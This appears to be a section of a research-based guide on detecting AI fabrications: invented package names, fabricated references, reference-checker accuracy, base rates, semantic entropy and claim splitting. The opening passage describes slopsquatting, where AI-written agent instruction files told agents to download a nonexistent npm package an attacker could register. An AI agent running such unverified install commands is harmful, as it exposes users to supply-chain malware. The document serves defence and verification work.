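An invented package name can spread without an attacker. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name `react-codeshift`, a blend of the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, to a set of AI-written instruction files for software agents. People copied the files until 237 repositories contained instructions for agents to download and run a package that didn't exist. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 before anyone else could.

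After the burst of automatic downloads that every new package gets, the empty package had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded it.

Attackers also invent package names without help from a model. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes an attacker who apparently generated names by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. A large number of strange package names is therefore weak evidence of slopsquatting.

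#### Checking more than the name

Once an attacker has registered a package name, an existence check approves it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore gave their detector a second check, of features such as how many people maintain a package and whether it links to its source code. About half of the 179 names the detector flagged were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have approved them.

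That share may be too high. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on registered packages, and correct programs that use the imaging package Pillow contain the line `import PIL`. The detector checked its list of such aliases only when a name was missing from PyPI, so some of the flagged programs may have been fine. But a user who guesses from `import PIL` that the package is called `pil` will install the wrong one.

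Asking the model again helped only a little. Given 300 prompts, many designed to provoke inventions, Llama 3.1 8B produced a flagged name or no usable code on 114. Retrying fixed 28 of these, and passing most of the rest to a larger Llama model fixed another 14. This is a weak test of Willison's idea of feeding the error back to the model, because the retries mainly sampled a new answer with more randomness. Spracklen and colleagues had found that more randomness leads to more invented packages.

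*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model as it writes to prevent all invented package names. This is feasible because a registry lists every valid name, but no such list exists for true sentences. Even for package names, a perfect filter of this kind would accept `tabula` because it is registered.

### Formal claims are cheap to check in any subject

Some claims in prose are as easy to check as code. If a report quotes a sentence from a document, a text search can show in seconds whether the sentence is there. A program can also test whether a DOI leads to a paper with the right title, or whether a column of figures adds up. Each of these claims has a fixed form and an exact rule for comparing it with something else.

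The rule covers only the form. A report could exactly quote "the treatment reduces mortality" from a paper whose full sentence is "There is no evidence that the treatment reduces mortality." A search for the quote would succeed, but a person would still have to read the page to see that the quote misrepresents the paper.

Mathematics shows that how easily a claim can be checked depends more on its form than on its subject. Experts can take months to check a proof written in ordinary language, and Son and colleagues found that models sometimes invent sources when they attempt such a proof. For a proof written in Lean, a formal language, a program checks each step against fixed rules. If a step relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean rejects it, just as Python rejects `name.reverse()`.

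Cunningham (2025, *LLM verification*) notes that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with tools such as Lean, and programmers check code with tests. He predicts that other documents will soon come with a checklist on which several models have confirmed, for example, that the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent. Such a checklist could be useful, but a model's confirmation is a different kind of evidence from a proof that Lean accepts. The model has to interpret each claim and find a source for it, and it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the document. How often automated checkers get this right has to be measured.

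Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and decide whether it means what the mathematicians intended.

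## How well people and software detect fabricated claims

Unlike the proof checker Lean, a program that looks up references sometimes rejects real works or accepts invented ones, because titles can be misspelt, records can be missing, and papers can change titles between preprint and journal. Deciding whether a real source supports a claim is even harder.

### Looking up a reference

A program that checks whether a cited work exists usually splits the reference into fields (title, authors, year, venue and identifier), searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and compares the fields with the closest record. It then accepts the reference, rejects it or leaves the decision to a person.

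SourceVerify, which Smith and colleagues used to check references from 38 models, gives each field in a reference a score of 1 for a match, −1 for a contradiction, and 0 if it can't confirm the field. Partial matches get an intermediate score. The title and identifier each carry 25% of the weight, the authors 20%, and the year and venue 15% each.

Such a score can hide a serious error. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) found a published reference that had a real paper's title, DOI and conference but credited the paper to three prominent researchers who had not written it. If the year is also right, the reference scores 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.60. A reference with the right title, identifier and authors but the wrong year and venue would score only 0.40. A useful checker therefore reports which fields don't match as well as the total score.

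To validate SourceVerify, four people judged 288 references, 13 of them twice, which gave 301 ratings:

| SourceVerify's verdict | Ratings | Real, according to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 75 | 75 |
| Verified with an error | 61 | 61 |
| Needs a human check | 66 | 14 |
| Unverified | 99 | 3 |

If only the first two verdicts count as "real", SourceVerify agreed with the raters 94.4% of the time. It never certified a fabricated work. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that it failed to confirm, and each of those references had at least one wrong detail. With 148 ratings of "not real", the true rate of false approvals could still be as high as about 2%.

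The table also suggests that a person could sensibly decide the 66 uncertain cases and leave the other 235 to the program, which would get three wrong. The other authors left out Smith's ratings because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence.

Other checkers have done worse in independent tests. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they couldn't trace.

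| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed almost no problems, but it flagged half of the good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe designed it to run offline on an ordinary laptop within seconds (*HalluCiteChecker*, 2026). It will not find a history book, for example, because it searches local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science.

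*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabricated references from NeurIPS papers. A test also needs real references, because a program that flagged every reference would have caught all 100 fabrications.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds. Its program first checks a store of references it has already verified, then searches the web, and uses slower scholarly databases only for cases still unresolved. On references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 bad ones and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 good ones (5.2%). It checked ten references in about 11 seconds. These are the best results here on a large set, though they come from the program's developers, who count a reference as fake if any main field is wrong.

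### Why most flags can be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many references are fabricated. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references, wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and examines 10,000 references from each of three sources:

| Source | Fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Real but flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, 0.3% fabricated | 30 | 29 | 499 | 5% |
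| A mixed collection, 5% fabricated | 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Lists a model wrote from memory, 40% fabricated | 4,000 | 3,800 | 300 | 93% |

In general, if *b* is the share of fabricated references, *h* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The first row is close to a journal's situation, since Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated. An editor who treated each flag as proof would wrongly reject about 17 genuine references for every fabricated one caught. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%. However, only one or two of the nearly 9,500 unflagged references would be fabricated.

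A researcher can also mistake false alarms for fabricated citations. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit in November and corrected the figure to 0.14%, or 13 fabrications among 9,012 references (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026).

None of the 939 citations in the original count matched a fabricated reference. The program read the papers as PDFs, whose text often lost its spaces, so it treated a valid DOI and the words after it as one invalid identifier. Another 208 "citations" matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. The program also failed to extract any citations from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

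The second audit used the authors' source files, which removed most of these errors, but its automatic stage still flagged 49 references as likely fabrications when only five of them were. It missed another eight fabrications because their titles were so similar to real ones that the program classed them as partial matches. İlter found those eight by reading the entries, with Claude preparing the verdicts for review. No second person checked the verdicts, so the total could be off by a few.

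Denny and colleagues had a similar experience when they checked 113,588 references from computing education papers. Automatic matching and a first round of manual coding left 464 suspicious references, and careful searches confirmed 30 of these, or about 6%, as fabricated. Errors in the publisher's data caused many of the earlier false alarms. Of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match, 229 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. In one case, the database had split the surname "Chesñevar" in two. The 30 are a minimum, since Denny and colleagues counted a reference only if they could show that some of its details were false.

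Both audits also show that a quick search for the title isn't enough. Of the 30 fabricated references, 17 had the title of a real paper and at least some invented authors. Among İlter's 13, two also had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. A checker who only tested whether the identifier worked would have approved them.

### Checks that need no database

A model tends to recall the same real paper each time but to invent a different false one. This makes it possible to filter references without looking them up. Naser compared the titles that ten models gave in answer to the same prompts, and also the titles that each model gave when it answered a prompt three times:

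| Where the title appeared | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

Keeping only the references that two models agree on removes most fabrications, and keeping only those that a single model repeats works nearly as well. The 95.6% figure may be too high for references recalled from memory, because in some of Naser's prompts the models chose papers from a list of candidates, and two models that copy from the same list will agree on real titles. Naser gives no separate figure for answers from memory.

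The filter also discards real papers that only one model recalls, and these are likely to be the obscure ones that a specialist most needs. It works better with models from different companies. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54% of the titles that either gave, while most pairs shared 15–25%, so agreement between the two GPT-5 models is weaker evidence that a title is real. Models can also agree on an invention that is short and easy to predict, as with the 104 nonexistent package names that all five of Churilov's models produced.

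Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with 27 features such as title length, the number of authors and the form of the DOI. Its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes, was 0.876, so it rates a random unconfirmed reference as more suspicious than a random confirmed one 87.6% of the time.

Short author lists were among the strongest signs of a fabricated reference. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the confirmed references and 5% of the others. The classifier's average AUC was 0.834 on references from a model it had not seen in training, but only 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. It put 79% of references in the right class, which is far too low to justify rejecting a reference on its result alone. It can help decide which references to look up first.

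### Asking the same question several times

Repetition can also reveal uncertainty about ordinary facts. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues introduced a measure called semantic entropy, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes as a way to detect hallucinations without an external knowledge base. The program asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

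*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose a model answers ten times that Harvard dates from 1636, in various wordings. All ten answers mean the same thing, so *H* is 0. For the small-town historical society, the model says 1924 five times and gives five other years once each. *H* is then 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 2.2 bits, which is a good reason to look the year up.

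Answers have to be grouped by meaning because "1636" and "It was founded in 1636" are the same answer in different words. Long answers are harder to group, since two biographies can give the same birthplace but different birth dates.

*H* does not reveal an error that the model repeats in every answer. If all ten answers are 1924, *H* is 0, just as for Harvard, although the society dates from 1931. A model may repeat an error because its training text contains it or often mentions two names together, such as Obama and Chicago.

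Models often give the same wrong answer twice. When Kalai and colleagues had models abstain if two answers disagreed, between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers remained, depending on the model. Matching answers are therefore only moderate evidence of knowledge, although differing answers are strong evidence of guessing.

### Breaking a text into claims

According to *ElementCheck* (2026), automated fact-checkers usually find the claims in a text, retrieve evidence and then predict a verdict. They can fail at any stage, by missing a claim, retrieving the wrong document or misreading the right one. Checking takes longer as the number of claims grows, so a checker of long texts has to trade precision against speed.

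Many programs split each sentence into small claims before they search. The sentence about the historical society and the old courthouse would become six claims, each with its own search and verdict. Researchers disagree about how much this helps:

- *CREDENCE* (2026) found that splitting raised the accuracy of a fact-checker with 8 billion parameters on all five tests. The gain was 0.2 percentage points on a test whose claims were already simple, and 25.8 points on SciFact, a set of dense scientific claims.
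- *TriQua* (2026) used a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and gave it the evidence. Judging whole claims produced an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 86.2, compared with 81.1 to 85.9 for three methods of splitting. On SciFact, too, whole claims did better.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains from splitting when each small claim had its own matching evidence and reliable labels. Without these, splitting helped less and sometimes did harm.

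These results are compatible if splitting mainly helps when a weak model can't handle several facts at once, or when a search would otherwise find evidence for only part of a sentence. *TriQua*'s test involved no search, so it could not show the second benefit.

*CREDENCE* combines the verdicts on a sentence's small claims by majority, so the sentence about the society would pass with a wrong founding year if its other five claims were true. A reader checking whether a sentence is safe to quote needs a stricter rule that rejects the sentence if any claim is false.

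*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined claims that an automated fact-checker had misjudged. The fact-checker sometimes accepted a statement with several parts because the evidence supported one of them, and sometimes relied on ambiguous or outdated evidence.

#### How well programs judge support

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared a program's labels with people's. Pairs of graduate students read 50 sentences from a research agent's work, together with the material the agent had used. They chose among six labels, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", and a third person settled disagreements. The program, which used GPT-5 mini as its judge, gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%.

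The students didn't always agree with each other either. Their kappa was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, the raters in the SourceVerify study agreed on all 13 references that two of them judged. That is a small sample, but the difference is unsurprising, since a paper either exists or doesn't, while how well it supports a claim is often a matter of degree.

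Hirsch and colleagues used their program to find where errors enter a report. Research agents often consist of several models that pass notes to one another, and citations get lost in the process. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages copied from a single document lacked important context. When a model summarised all the documents from a search, 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake, which could be an unsupported claim or a missing citation.

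The model that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. About 31% of that model's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers then told the model not to use uncited information and gave it original passages instead of notes. Together, these changes added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that their citations supported. The modest gain suggests that the problem has other causes as well.

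### Real pages that do not support the claim

A search-connected assistant can cite a real, working page that has nothing to do with the claim. To measure how often this happens, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (*DeepTRACE*, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025, split the answers into statements and had GPT-5 judge whether each cited page supported its statement.

| System | Citations that supported the statement |
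|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79% |
| You.com, deep research | 72% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50% |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 31% |

Gemini's figure is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of pages that they could not open, so dead links don't explain the low figures. Even in the best system, about one citation in five led to a page that did not support the statement. Sometimes another page cited in the same answer did support it, and the system had attached the wrong link.

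The exact percentages deserve some caution. The systems are more than a year old, and GPT-5's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of two people who judged 100 of the pairs. But having people make all of the roughly 80,000 judgments would have cost about $167,000, assuming five minutes each at the $25 an hour the researchers paid their annotators.

A study by the BBC and the EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, found that 20% of AI assistants' answers about news had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* also reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems. Because the 20% figure counts outdated information as well as invented details, it is an upper limit on the share of answers that contained a seriously misleading invention.

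### What readers notice

People can usually find fabricated references when they look for them, but most readers don't look. All 30 fabrications that Denny and colleagues confirmed were in papers that had passed peer review and the publisher's checks. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of the ACL 2026 conference found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers, but only when they checked the final versions. Reviewers read mainly for the argument and have no reason to stop and check a plausible title in a list of 60 references.

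Fluent writing seems to make errors harder to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes three rounds in which people evaluated chatbots' answers. They recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and better written. This doesn't show whether the style itself misled them, because plausible errors are harder to spot even when the writing is clumsy.

People's own accounts fit this pattern. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and another 14% were unsure. Of those who had encountered them, 58% said the main sign was poor quality, typically commenting that an answer contradicted common sense or was simply wrong. Looking for poor quality helps readers notice a muddled paragraph, but not a plausible fabrication such as an invented review of welded steel connections in a real journal.

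Persuasion experiments provide indirect evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a preregistered experiment with 900 participants and 600 debates, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents. The paper treats this result as evidence that fluency makes people less sceptical. The personal information could explain the result just as well, and the participants were debating political opinions, not checking facts.

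None of this shows how much a confident tone or links add to a reader's trust. An experiment could measure this by showing the same false claim to some readers with a citation and to others without one, and varying the tone separately. A link tells readers where to look, but the results for search-connected assistants give little reason to believe a claim merely because a link follows it.

#### Asking another model for help

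A second model can speed up a check, but it can also mislead the person doing it. Shi and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same references as their own program. There were two test sets, one with references that the researchers had altered and one with errors from real manuscripts. The table shows the share of good references that each model wrongly called fake:

| Model | Set with altered references | Set from real manuscripts |
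|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% |

The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude differ sharply between the two sets, although Shi and colleagues regard the sets as consistent. Someone who tried GPT-5.2 on the first set would conclude that every reference it flags is fabricated, then use it on a real manuscript and reject nearly half of the good references. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be tested on messy references to find out.

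The researchers also tried chatbots whose reasoning they could observe. These did not reliably search even when explicitly told to, and the researchers couldn't trace where the evidence came from. A verdict of "this paper exists" may therefore be another answer from memory. A model's help is much safer when it includes the matching record or the supporting passage, because the person can then check the evidence instead of relying on the model's verdict.

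### A procedure for a reader with limited time

With half an hour and a report of ordinary length, a reader might spend ten minutes on whether the important sources exist and the other twenty on what they say. This order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Mark the few claims that would do real harm if they were false, and start with their references.
2. Look up each of these references and compare the title and all the authors with the record. A matching title or a working identifier isn't enough, since 17 of the 30 fabrications in the computing education papers had real titles.
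3. If the list is long, run a reference checker and look up by hand whatever it flags. In a list that a model wrote from memory, most flags will be right. In a published paper, nearly all of them may be false alarms, so "not found" should mean "search again".
4. After one clear fabrication, check the whole list. Fabrications cluster, and 11 of the 13 that İlter found were in two of the 50 papers.
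5. Open the sources for the most important claims and find the supporting passage. Depending on the system, between a fifth and two-thirds of the citations in the 2025 test failed at this point. If the passage is hard to find, ask the model for an exact quotation and search the page for it.
6. For an important fact without a source, ask the question again in two or three new conversations. If the answers differ, don't use any of them. If they agree, the fact still needs a source, because a model can repeat the same error.
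7. Leave out or label any important claim that remains unchecked when the time runs out.
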